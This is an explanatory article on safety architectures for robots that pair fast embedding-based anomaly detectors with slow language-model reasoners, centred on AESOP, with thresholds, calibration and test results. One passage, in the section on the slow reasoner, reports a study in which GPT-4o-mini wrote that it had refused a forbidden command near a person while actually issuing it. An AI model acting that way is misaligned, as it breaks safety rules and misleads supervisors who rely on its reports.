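# Fast anomaly detectors paired with slow language-model reasoners in safety-critical robot control

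## Why pair a fast anomaly detector with a slow language model?

Robots that fly, drive or handle objects rely on learned software that works well in familiar conditions and unpredictably in unfamiliar ones. One proposed safeguard is a pair of monitors that run at different speeds. A small, fast detector compares each new observation with the robot's past observations and raises an alarm when the match is poor. The robot queries a large language model only after an alarm. The model assesses whether the situation is dangerous and selects a safety response, or fallback, such as landing elsewhere. Because the model takes seconds to answer while the robot keeps moving, the design also needs a planner that keeps the fallbacks possible until the answer arrives.

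A delivery drone may find its landing pad occupied. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of this case with a small quadrotor and a system called AESOP. The quadrotor had to land on a red box in a room littered with a bicycle tyre, a football and a drill. It could also land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. In one scenario, another quadrotor was already on the red box, so the right choice was the blue box. In a second, both boxes were occupied, so the right choice was the holding zone. In a third, there was a keyboard on the ground, an object the drone had never seen. The detector raised an alarm, and the language model correctly decided to continue the landing.

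An engineer could write a rule for the occupied pad, or train a classifier to recognise obstructed pads. Neither would help with a pad covered in ice or burning debris. The argument for adding a language model starts from the fact that nobody can list everything that might be wrong with a landing pad.

### Why rare dangers escape training

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a "closed-world assumption" behind much machine learning, which is that the data a system meets in service will come from the same distribution as its training and test data. The paper gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The detector isn't designed to recognise Chinese signs. It is meant to recognise rare European signs, but these appear in so few training images that the model may never learn them.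 Training reduces a model's average error, and a handful of images among many thousands barely affects that average. Collecting more examples helps up to a point, but some situations are too expensive or dangerous to stage.

Anomalies are harder to detect when every object in the scene is familiar. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from two failures of Tesla cars on public roads. In one, a truck was carrying unlit traffic lights. The car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car, and the autopilot disengaged. In the other, a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard made cars brake unnecessarily. It is hard to blame any one component, because the truck was carrying real traffic lights, the billboard did show what looked like a stop sign, and cars should obey stop signs. Even a perception model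 that measured its own uncertainty perfectly could have classified both scenes as normal.

An anomaly is an observation unlike those on which the robot has proved reliable. It may be harmless, as the keyboard was. A semantic anomaly is dangerous because of what the scene means, not because the robot has crossed a measurable limit such as a minimum distance. Elhafsi and colleagues use the term only for odd combinations of ordinary things. The AESOP work extends it to cases like a landing pad on fire, where an aircraft can estimate the pad's position with high confidence and still land in the flames. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's account of its own software, gives the similar example of a vehicle on fire on the road ahead.

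People understand such scenes at a glance because they know what billboards are for and what fire does. Language models have learned much of this background knowledge from text, which is the reason to put one on a robot.

### Control steps, embeddings and generated text

A robot's control software runs in a loop. On each pass, it reads the sensors, estimates the robot's position and speed, computes a command and sends it to the motors. The number of passes per second is the control rate. AESOP's quadrotor could comfortably run at about 10 passes per second (10 Hz), so anything that runs on every pass must finish within a tenth of a second.

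A model can compute an embedding in that time because it takes only one pass through the network. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text or an image, and inputs with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. In AESOP's hardware tests, an object detector first turned the camera image into short phrases, such as an object "on the red box", in 25 milliseconds on average. A small language model called MPNet then turned the phrases into a vector in another 28 milliseconds. Both ran on the kind of small computer a drone can carry.

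A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or piece of a word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must run its network again for every token and cannot compute them all in parallel. If each token takes 30 milliseconds, for example, 200 tokens of reasoning take six seconds. Compressing the model reduces the computation in each pass but, as Sinha and colleagues point out, it still leaves a long sequence of passes. An engineer could ask for a one-word answer, but answers tend to be better when the model writes out its reasoning first, which is called chain of thought.

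Querying a larger model in a data centre adds network delay. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average over such a link and GPT-4 took 18.9. AESOP's simulated quadrotor, flying at around 2.5 metres per second, would cover nearly 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, so current delays may differ, but newer models still take time to generate answers token by token.

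The last basic idea is model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller uses a mathematical model of the robot's motion to compute a short trajectory at every step. The trajectory, four seconds long in AESOP's simulations, must make progress on the task and respect limits on the motors and on where the robot may go. The robot carries out only the first command. A tenth of a second later, the controller discards the rest and plans again from where the robot now is. MPC is useful for safety because it plans a few seconds ahead, so an engineer can require that every plan leave an escape route open.

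### From spotting anomalies to acting on them

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor to detect anomalies in a car's camera view, which it checked twice a second. An object detector listed the objects in view, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then assessed whether each was common to see while driving, whether it could influence the car, and whether the car could drive safely in its presence. The researchers rebuilt the two Tesla cases in CARLA, a driving simulator, and added scenes with strange objects near the road, such as an elephant or an aeroplane. Without a monitor, the edge cases made the simulated car stop in places like the middle of an intersection or a freeway. The researchers had programmed the car to stop at any stop sign it detected, so the simulation shows how the failure comes about but doesn't show how a commercial car would behave.

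The language-model monitor caught 92 percent of the anomalies. A detector based on the perception model's confidence caught 30 percent, and one based on visual resemblance to normal scenes caught 48 percent. The comparison with the confidence-based detector slightly favors the language model, which raised false alarms on 22 percent of normal observations, while the confidence-based detector did so on only 7 percent. The comparison with the resemblance-based detector is fairer because its false-alarm rate was nearly the same, at 21 percent. Many of the language model's errors came from the object detector, which reported billboards that weren't there. When the simulator supplied correct descriptions of the scene, the language model caught every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8 percent.

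The ranking reversed on another test, which measured how well each method found plain errors by the object detector. The language model caught 9 percent of them and the confidence-based detector caught 80 percent, with similar false-alarm rates. Understanding what a scene means does not replace checking whether perception works. It also does not help with failures that nothing in the scene explains. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm put blocks into bowls, and the language model flagged 86 percent of the objects that looked confusingly like a block or a bowl. But the arm failed in roughly 30 percent of trials even when no such object was on the table.

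For a moving robot, the biggest gap in these results is timing. The researchers counted a hit if the monitor raised an alert at any point while the anomaly was in view, so an alert in the last frame scored as well as one in the first. They also did not address recovery. The system might identify the traffic lights as cargo, but it had no way to determine what the car should do next or whether the car could still do it.

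Later in 2023, three members of the same Stanford group studied how to recover once a monitor detects a problem. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) simulates an aircraft that taxis down a runway and steers by a learned vision system. After 20 seconds it begins to rain, the position estimates degrade, and the aircraft leaves the runway in all 20 runs. A monitor can detect when the estimates degrade, but the fallback it triggers may also be unsafe. For example, a drone that drops when its vision fails may land on a road or in trees. Earlier work tended to assume that some fallback, such as handing over to a human, was always safe.

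Their remedy was to plan ahead for a recovery region, a set of states that the robot can enter and then remain in safely. Formally, a set $\mathcal{X}_R$ of permitted states is a recovery region under a control rule $\pi_R$ if

$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in \mathcal{X}_R$$

for every state $x$ in the set and every disturbance $w$ within assumed bounds. Here $f$ gives the robot's next state, and $g(x)$ stands for the measurements that remain trustworthy after the learned perception has failed. A drone on the ground with zero speed and zero thrust meets the condition trivially. It needs no obstacle detector, because it isn't going anywhere. The planner then changes normal flight as little as possible while making sure that a path into such a region always exists.

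This design provided a fallback but no time for a slow judgement about which fallback suited the scene, because its monitor was a numerical score that triggered the fallback directly. AESOP, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2024, joined the two lines of work. It replaced the continual questioning of a language model with a quick comparison of embeddings, and consulted the language model only after that comparison raised an alarm. It also gave the planner a latency bound $K$, the longest wait for an answer that the planner allows for. Most earlier robots that consulted language models online had avoided this problem by working on tasks where timing hardly mattered. A robot arm at a table can stop until the answer arrives, whereas a quadrotor in flight can wait only briefly, if at all.

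### The division of labour

At every control step, the fast detector checks whether the current observation is unusual. It can be small because it only has to compare observations with a record of normal ones and doesn't have to recognize danger. Sinha and colleagues write on the AESOP project page that it detects differences from earlier experience and does not directly predict failure.

The slow language model decides whether an anomaly matters and, if so, what the robot should do, neither of which the detector can determine. The model receives a description of the scene and a list of $d$ possible fallbacks, and it outputs a single number. Zero means carry on, and a number from 1 to $d$ selects a fallback and its recovery region. The model can only choose from these options and does not steer the robot. For the quadrotor above, the options were carrying on, the blue box and the holding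 zone.

From the moment of the alarm, the planner follows a path from which every fallback on the list stays reachable for $K$ steps, so the robot can still act on the language model's answer if it arrives within that time. In practice, this usually makes the robot slow down.

The detector, language model and planner work badly if any one of them is missing. With only the detector monitoring it, the drone would abandon its delivery because of a harmless keyboard. With only the language model, called at every step, each answer would describe a scene the drone had already left. With neither monitor, the planner could not tell an icy pad from a dry one.

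In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, argued against relying on a single large, fast model to do everything. He said that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate. AESOP limits the effect of such errors by letting the language model choose only from routes that the planner has already checked against the robot's physical limits. The language model can still choose the wrong route, and it won't assess anything the detector misses.

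### What the comparison with human thought explains

Sinha and colleagues compare this pairing to dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The theory divides thought into a quick, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind. They give the example of a driver who manages most of a journey without careful thought. When something odd appears, the driver begins to reason, often lifting off the accelerator first to gain time.

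The comparison with fast and slow human thinking explains two features of the design. Surprise triggers the slow reasoner, so the robot doesn't have to deliberate constantly, and the robot slows down because time to reason is worth the delay. The comparison explains little else. AESOP's fast detector doesn't control the robot the way a driver's intuition controls a car. The MPC planner does that, and it has no counterpart in the theory. The detector and the reasoner aren't different kinds of system either, since both are language models, one used to compute a vector and the other to write text. And whether the robot completes its task doesn't depend on whether people really think in two modes.

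The label also covers designs that work quite differently. Waymo (2026) uses "thinking fast and slow" to describe a system that processes sensor data rapidly for instantaneous control and uses a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, for deliberate reasoning. Waymo splits the system this way because a car must react quickly, a reason that doesn't depend on human psychology. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where milliseconds matter.

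The designs most easily confused with AESOP are the dual-system policies of recent humanoid robots. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines these as a VLM that interprets the scene joined to an "action expert" that determines the movements. In *Helix*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, the VLM runs at 7 to 9 Hz and updates a vector that a smaller network reads as it moves the upper body at 200 Hz. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), which cites Kahneman as its inspiration, runs its VLM at 10 Hz and its action module at 120 Hz. In both systems, the slow model contributes to every ordinary movement without waiting for an alarm, and its makers train it together with the fast model to produce those movements. It can run several times a second because it passes on internal vectors instead of first writing out its reasoning. When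 the slow model in Helix lags, the fast one works from a slightly stale vector, and Figure includes that lag in training. In AESOP, the drone may already have flown past the last point from which it could reach the blue box if the language model overruns its allotted time.

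## How does the fast detector recognise that something is unusual?

AESOP's fast detector is built from normal examples alone because examples of anomalies are rarely available for training. It gives each observation a score that rises with how unusual the observation is, and the robot raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

### From a camera image to a vector

The quadrotor's object detector, OWL-ViT, can search for anything a user describes in words, rather than only a fixed list of object classes. The software inserts the detector's phrases into a standard paragraph that introduces the robot and its monitor, gives the robot's current task, lists the detected objects and asks whether any of them fall outside normal operation. The embedding model turns the whole paragraph into one vector without generating a reply to the question.

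The text around an object's label matters because, in early experiments, Sinha and colleagues found that the label alone did not capture how the object related to the robot or to other things in the scene. For example, the label "drone" does not distinguish a drone on the floor of the quadrotor's room, which was ordinary clutter, from one on the landing box, which was a hazard.

Before the robot goes into service, engineers run recordings of normal operation through the same steps and store the resulting vectors in the embedding cache. For the quadrotor's cache, the researchers flew the quadrotor in circles above the cluttered room and recorded every distinct phrase from the object detector. They then wrote a paragraph for every combination of up to four phrases and embedded each one. This produces a large cache from a short flight, but it assumes that any mixture of familiar things is normal.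 That assumption would fail for the truck carrying traffic lights, since trucks and traffic lights are both familiar. The assumption was safer in the quadrotor's room because the phrases also recorded where each object lay.

### Scores and thresholds

To score a new observation, the software compares its vector $e_t$ with every vector $e_i$ in the cache. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest score takes the best match in the cache and puts a minus sign in front of it, so that a higher score means a stranger observation:

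$$s(e_t) = -\max_i\, \cos(e_t, e_i), \qquad \text{where } \cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

One odd recording in the cache can make an odd observation look normal under this rule. Top-k scoring reduces the problem by using the $k$ closest vectors instead of only the closest. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far the new vector lies from the average of the whole cache, relative to the cache's spread in that direction. In the AESOP tests, the choice made little difference once the cache covered all the normal concepts. With a sparse cache, the single best match and the Mahalanobis distance did badly for most models, and values of $k$ between 3 and 10 were safer. However, the single best match worked best for the quadrotor, which the researchers attributed to how little the scene varied.

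The threshold $\tau$ comes from the normal data too. The software takes each stored vector out of the cache in turn, scores it against the rest, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share $\alpha$ of these scores fall at or below it:

$$\tau = \min\left\{ q : \text{at least } \alpha N \text{ of the scores } s_1, \dots, s_N \text{ are at most } q \right\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of stored vectors, and $s_i$ is the score of vector $e_i$ against the others. Each vector must be removed from the set before it is scored, because otherwise it would match itself perfectly and score −1. With $\alpha = 0.95$, about 5 percent of the normal recordings score above the threshold. The false alarm rate on similar scenes should be roughly the same, and even a low rate can produce many false alarms over a long mission.

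The researchers set the quadrotor's threshold differently. They collected a second set of images with unfamiliar objects and obstructed landing boxes, and chose a threshold that caught at least 90 percent of those anomalies. This is sensible when engineers can stage some anomalies, but it tunes the detector to the kinds they thought of.

### A worked example

Suppose the cache holds three vectors of two numbers each: $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

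| Stored vector | Closest other vector | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| $b$ | $c$ | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| $c$ | $b$ | 0.96 | −0.96 |

With $\alpha = 0.95$ and only three scores, the threshold is the highest score, so $\tau = -0.80$. Now the robot observes $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Its similarities to $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −0.60, 0 and 0.28, so its score is −0.28. This is above the threshold, so the robot raises the alarm.

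A milder case is $(0.28, 0.96)$. Its closest match is $c$, with a similarity of 0.936, so it scores −0.936 and passes as normal. Suppose the engineers now add one more normal recording, $d = (0.96, 0.28)$, which lies close to $a$. Until now, the threshold was higher because $a$ had no close match among the stored vectors. With $d$ in the cache, all four stored vectors score −0.96 and the threshold drops to −0.96. The mild case still scores −0.936, which is now above the threshold, so adding a normal recording has made the detector raise an alarm for an observation it previously accepted.

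### Tests on written scenes

For the main test of the detector, Sinha and colleagues wrote scenes as short lists of objects, without images, for three imaginary robots. The robots were a warehouse arm that sorted goods on a conveyor belt (1,551 scenes), a driverless taxi (840 scenes), and an air taxi that flew between buildings and landed on them (18,400 scenes). The anomalies included a leaking bleach bottle on the belt, a blank speed-limit sign and a rooftop on fire. The detector only had to label each scene as nominal or anomalous, whether or not the anomaly was dangerous.

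The researchers tried nine embedding models with top-5 scoring and a threshold at the 95th percentile. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 the same descriptions and asked it for a label, either directly or after reasoning about each object. On the air-taxi scenes, which were the hardest, MPNet reached an accuracy of 0.93 and Mistral 0.94. GPT-4 reached 0.75 with a direct answer and 0.86 with chain of thought. MPNet has about 110 million parameters and Mistral about 7 billion, so size mattered little here. Training mattered more, since MPNet, whose developers trained it to give similar sentences similar embeddings, often beat a general language model three times its size.

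The lead over GPT-4 depends partly on the threshold. Lowering it to the 75th percentile reduced both MPNet and Mistral to 0.83, slightly below GPT-4 with chain of thought. A drop is expected because this threshold flags about a quarter of normal scenes.

Accuracy also depends on what the cache contains. It rose with the logarithm of the number of recordings, so each doubling of the data added about the same gain, but it rose in direct proportion to the share of normal concepts that the cache covered. For a taxi company, another thousand hours on the same motorway would therefore add less than a few hours among roadworks, horse riders and street markets. The figures of 0.93 and 0.94 come from caches that held 80 percent of the normal scenes and included practically every normal concept in the dataset, which is a more complete record than any robot working in a city will have.

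The embedding detector had a record of what an air taxi normally meets, whereas GPT-4 had to rely on general knowledge. The result therefore shows that a record of past experience helps more with this task than general knowledge does, not that a small model understands scenes better than GPT-4. Sinha and colleagues argued that the record was too long to reasonably fit within GPT-4's input limit. Newer models accept far longer inputs, so the comparison would now be worth repeating with the same record given to both, although a long input would also slow the language model.

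### Why a swarm of birds looks like a bird

In the air-taxi scenes, a flying bird was normal and a large swarm of birds was an anomaly. The difference would matter a great deal to a pilot, but the two descriptions share nearly all their words because both objects are birds in flight and the surrounding text is identical. An embedding mainly reflects a text's topic, so the number of birds may shift the vector only slightly. A threshold loose enough to accept the ordinary variation between normal scenes can therefore accept the swarm too.

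Sinha and colleagues report that other normal concepts in the cache, such as a blimp or a quadcopter, help separate a bird from a swarm. They don't explain how, but the worked example suggests one mechanism. When the cache is sparse, many normal vectors have no close neighbours, so the threshold has to be loose to pass them. As the cache fills up, normal vectors find closer matches, the threshold tightens, and the small gap between a bird and a swarm becomes enough to tell them apart. If this is right, filling gaps anywhere in the cache can improve detection elsewhere, and engineers can't judge the detector by checking a few anomalies against a few normal scenes.

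### What the driving simulator showed

The researchers then tested the detector on camera images from the simulated drives that Elhafsi and colleagues had built around the two Tesla failures. They first corrected the object detector's labels, deleting objects that weren't there and adding anomalies it had missed. With these labels, Mistral caught 95 percent of the anomalies, with false alarms on 5 percent of normal images. Its accuracy averaged 0.94, but was at most 0.70 with the uncorrected labels. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, reached 0.90 by looking at the pictures and reasoning about them.

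The drop occurred because OWL-ViT learned from photographs and the simulator's images are computer graphics, so it often described an ordinary stop sign as "a picture of a stop sign". One of the two anomalies in the test was a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. When the ordinary sign and the billboard have the same description, no embedding model, however large, can tell the two scenes apart. Sinha and colleagues present the corrected labels as a stand-in for a real vehicle with a reliable object detector. This is a fair test of the embedding step alone, but weak evidence for the whole chain, because the person correcting the labels knew where the anomalies were.

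Speed is also a problem. Mistral was accurate on the driving images, but it took 0.32 seconds per embedding on the quadrotor's onboard computer. That is more than three control steps at 10 Hz, so Mistral was too slow to run at every step on that hardware. MPNet was fast enough, but it missed 31 percent of the anomalies in the driving test, even with corrected labels. It tended to do worse as the number of objects in the image grew, and a street contains more objects than the written scenes, which had three at most.

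The detector can avoid the labels by embedding the image itself instead of a text description. The researchers tried this with CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It caught 86 percent of the anomalies with false alarms on 5 percent of normal images, about as good as GPT-4V with chain of thought. But its cache included normal images from the same simulated routes where the anomalies later appeared, so the result represents a car that meets something strange on a road it drives every day.

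When the researchers removed those routes from the cache, CLIP's false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 57 percent. CLIP's vectors reflect appearance as well as meaning, so an unfamiliar street produced an unfamiliar vector even when nothing on it was unusual. Mistral's false-alarm rate rose less, from 5 to 19 percent, because a text description leaves out the colour of the buildings and the angle of the light. MPNet's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on anomalies and on normal images, fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Sinha and colleagues write that the text-based detectors "do not suffer such performance drops", which is true only by comparison with CLIP. They don't explain the smaller drops. A likely cause is that a new route also has a different mix of objects, which the text does describe.

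### Newer fast detectors

AESOP's detector reduces a scene to one number, so an alarm doesn't indicate which object caused it. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) proposes a lightweight detector that uses embeddings from a vision model and also locates the anomaly in the image. Neither detector needs examples of anomalies.

AESOP also judges each moment separately, whereas *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses comparisons between embeddings in rules about the order of events. For example, an engineer can require that a gripper not drop an object before reaching the deposit box. The paper acknowledges that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinctions a monitor needs. The earlier example of the bird and the swarm shows this problem. The same weakness could affect FORTRESS, a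 later system that uses embeddings to mark unsafe regions.

Other recent detectors leave the meaning of the scene aside and monitor motion. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, monitor a robot arm by tracking points on the objects it handles together with the position of its joints and gripper. They train a normalizing flow, a neural network made of reversible steps that turns complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution. Because the steps are reversible, the network can compute how probable an observation is:

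$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p_Z\big(f_c(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $x$ is the movement of the tracked points over a short window, $c$ is the robot's state and task, and $f_c$ is the network. The first term on the right is the probability of the transformed data under the bell curve. The second corrects for how much the network stretched or squeezed the data. The anomaly score is the negative of the total, so improbable movements score high. The network learns only from successful demonstrations.

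RC-NF detects anomalies within 100 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Zhou and colleagues tested it in simulation on three kinds of failure: a gripper that stays open when it should close, an object that slips, and an arm that moves towards the wrong compartment. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. RC-NF averaged 0.93. GPT-5, the best of three vision-language models queried once per second, averaged 0.85. Most of the gap comes from the wrong-compartment failures, where RC-NF scored 0.97 and GPT-5 scored 0.49. The two scored almost the same on the open-gripper failures, with 0.93 for RC-NF and 0.91 for GPT-5.

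RC-NF would not have helped with the burning landing pad, because it has no representation of what fire is, but it can hand over to something that does. When a drawer closed while a real arm was carrying a ball towards it, RC-NF paused the arm and called on a human or a language-model planner to work out new steps. When a researcher moved the ball out of the gripper and back to the table, the arm returned to its starting position and tried again without any slow reasoning. AESOP queries the language model after every alarm, which seems unnecessary for faults as simple as a dropped ball.

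A robot's own plans can also reveal a problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for robots that plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap in time, so the monitor can compare what the robot previously planned for a given moment with what it plans now. Large and repeated disagreements suggest erratic behaviour, which calls for a quick response. A VLM separately checks for robots that behave consistently but make no progress, where a delay does less harm. Together, the two monitors caught over 97 percent of failures across simulated and real tasks. Agia monitors behaviour because an unfamiliar observation doesn't always lead to failure, which applies directly to AESOP. A behavioural monitor would probably have ignored the keyboard in the quadrotor's room, but it could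 also miss the burning pad if the drone's plans stayed consistent as it approached the flames.

AESOP's detector had its least favourable result in its clearest outside test, reported in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 240 runs of a small robotic crane with human operators. Nothing went wrong in 80 runs, something struck the load or its cable in 40, and the researchers weakened one of the three motors in 120. They turned the crane's joint positions and the operator's commands into text, embedded the text and compared it with normal runs, as AESOP does. With precise motion tracking, this method had an average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for random scores and 0.93 for the researchers' own system, AWARE. With ordinary cameras, the method scored 0.24 and AWARE scored 0.77.

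AWARE predicts the crane's next position with a learned model of its physics. It raises an alarm when the crane departs from the prediction or when the crane's estimated physical properties, such as motor strength, drift from normal. A weak motor affects how the crane moves over time, which a sentence full of joint angles represents poorly. A simple statistical distance on the raw numbers did nearly as well as the text embeddings, at 0.40 and 0.22. Beddow and colleagues conclude that detecting robot anomalies depends more on understanding motion than on understanding meaning. Their data can't support so general a claim, because none of the anomalies they tested depended on meaning. The result does show that AESOP's detector can't replace a mechanical fault monitor, and a delivery drone would need both.

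### What calibration can guarantee

All these detectors need a threshold. AESOP's threshold has no guaranteed error rate, but Sinha and colleagues suggest that conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds, could provide that guarantee.

In the simplest version, the engineer sets aside $n$ normal observations that are not in the cache, scores them, and sorts the scores in ascending order. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\varepsilon$, the engineer sets the threshold at the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$. With 99 observations and a target of 5 percent, that is the 95th score. If a new normal observation comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent. This holds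 for any embedding model, however the data are distributed. A 5 percent target requires at least 19 observations, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list and no finite threshold can guarantee that rate.

Zhou and colleagues set RC-NF's threshold in a similar way. They take the average score on one set of successful demonstrations and add the 95th percentile of the deviations from that average in a second set.

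The guarantee limits false alarms on normal observations but not missed anomalies, so a useless detector that scored every scene at random would still satisfy it. An engineer could instead calibrate on examples of anomalies to bound the rate of misses, but the bound would hold only for anomalies drawn from the same source as the examples. It would not cover the dangers that matter most here, because nobody has examples of them.

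Robot data also fit the assumption behind the ranking argument poorly. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so ten thousand frames from ten drives are not ten thousand separate draws. If one drive was in fog, a thousand frames share that fog. One remedy is to give each drive a single score, such as the highest score among its frames, and calibrate on those. The guarantee then applies to whole drives, and the engineer needs many more drives to provide it.

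The most serious limit appears when conditions change. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a camera system trained on daytime images is used at night. Old and new observations no longer come from the same source, so a new one is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With CLIP, a threshold meant to flag about 5 percent of normal images flagged 57 percent on the withheld routes, and a conformal threshold calibrated on the same familiar routes would have had the same trouble. If engineers know how the mix has changed, they can give more weight to the old observations that resemble the new conditions. This works for a robot that will drive at night more often than before, but not for one that has never driven at night, because it has no night observations to reweight.

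CLIP's alarms on new streets counted as errors only because the streets were harmless. The streets really were unlike the car's past experience, so the alarms were correct if the engineer wants the detector to flag anything unfamiliar. Extra alarms in unfamiliar territory are safer than none, but a car that queries its slow reasoner for more than half of what it sees has lost the benefit of a fast detector.

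The obvious response is to let the cache grow. Beddow and colleagues' system may also raise false alarms when a machine starts working in a new but harmless way, and they suggest updating its record of normal operation from time to time. Sinha and colleagues suggest using the slow reasoner's verdicts, so that a keyboard the reasoner has judged harmless doesn't trigger another query. This would reduce the number of queries, but if the language model wrongly judged a dangerous scene to be harmless, the scene would enter the cache as normal and the detector would raise no alarm the next time.

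## How does the slow reasoner choose a response, and how long does it take?

The slow reasoner's answer must be correct and must arrive while the robot can still act on it. A wrong answer can make the robot abandon its task for no reason or continue into a hazard. In the AESOP tests of 2024, the most accurate model was also by far the slowest.

### One call from start to finish

When an observation sets off the alarm, AESOP's language model receives the object detector's phrases for that observation rather than the picture. The prompt is much like the paragraph that the fast detector embeds, and the main difference is that it ends with an instruction on how to answer.

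If the landing box is occupied, the prompt might describe a quadrotor that has to land on the red box and whose camera shows another quadrotor on that box and a football on the ground. It might then list three options: 0 to carry on, 1 to land on the blue box and 2 to hover in the holding zone. It might end with an instruction to assess each object in turn and then write only the chosen number on the last line. The model writes a few sentences about the football and the other quadrotor, and ends with "1".

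A parser, a short piece of ordinary code, discards the sentences and passes only the number to the planner. The fixed template also keeps answers fairly steady in length, which makes their timing more predictable.

The parser can fail even when the model's reasoning is sound. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tested language models on multiple-choice questions about drone missions and scored the answers with two parsers. The strict parser accepted only a single letter, while the permissive one searched the text for a letter, even inside a longer sentence. The permissive parser measures what a model knows more fairly, but it would be risky on a robot. If a sentence rejects option 1 before recommending option 2, a permissive parser could pick option 1. A strict parser would find no answer in that sentence, so the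 engineer has to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

The written reasoning is not a reliable check on the answer either. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested language models that controlled a humanoid robot by issuing commands. In one logged case, a simulated person stood 0.6 metres away and the operator asked the robot to move forward at 50 percent speed, which the safety rules forbade. GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected the request, but it had issued the command at 50 percent speed, so a supervisor who read only the text would have thought the robot was standing still.

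### What a closed list allows and rules out

The robot can carry out an answer from a closed list because engineers and the planner have already worked out how to execute each option. If the model could answer freely, it might produce an instruction such as "land somewhere away from the fire." Other software would then have to turn that into coordinates, confirm that the place exists and is clear, and compute a route while the robot kept moving.

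The model can choose only from the responses the engineers listed. The quadrotor's model could not choose to land on a clear patch of floor beside the red box, however obvious that option was from the description. If all the listed landing places were dangerous, it could only pick one of them or carry on. The model also can't indicate uncertainty unless the list includes an option for it.

A partial remedy is to build the list from the scene. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small vessel. The software finds the open water in the camera image and draws short, numbered candidate paths across it. A vision-language model then picks a number, or keeps the vessel where it is when the choice is uncertain. The model is still limited to the listed options, but they fit the harbour in front of the vessel.

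Longer lists take longer to process. In *IntentNav* (2026), a wheeled robot used a VLM running on a laptop graphics card to search for objects. Each decision took about 712 milliseconds plus 60 milliseconds per candidate on the list, or about 0.9 seconds for three candidates and 1.9 seconds for twenty. A text label such as "blue box" probably takes less time to process than one of IntentNav's candidates, but an engineer still has some reason to keep the list short.

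The order of the options can matter too. Michelson and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured particular labels, such as "A", regardless of the options' content. In their own questions, C was the most common correct answer, so a model that always chose it would have scored 25.3 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for random guessing among seven options. An engineer could test for this bias by shuffling the fallbacks and checking whether the model still chooses the same one.

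### How often the 2024 models were right

Sinha and colleagues tested the models' judgement on the written air-taxi scenes they had used for the fast detector. They gave the models only anomalous scenes, and the models had to choose between continuing and falling back. Some anomalies were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path, and others were dangerous, such as a fighter jet. The researchers repeated the test, without Llama 2, on the warehouse scenes, where the dangers were obvious, such as a smoking battery on the conveyor belt. In the table, CoT stands for chain of thought, and models without that label answered directly.

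| Model | Aircraft: accuracy | Aircraft: dangers caught | Aircraft: needless fallbacks | Warehouse: accuracy | Warehouse: dangers caught | Warehouse: needless fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CoT | 90% | 89% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 65% | 6% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CoT | 77% | 82% | 28% | 74% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 97% | 54% | 64% | 100% | 73% |
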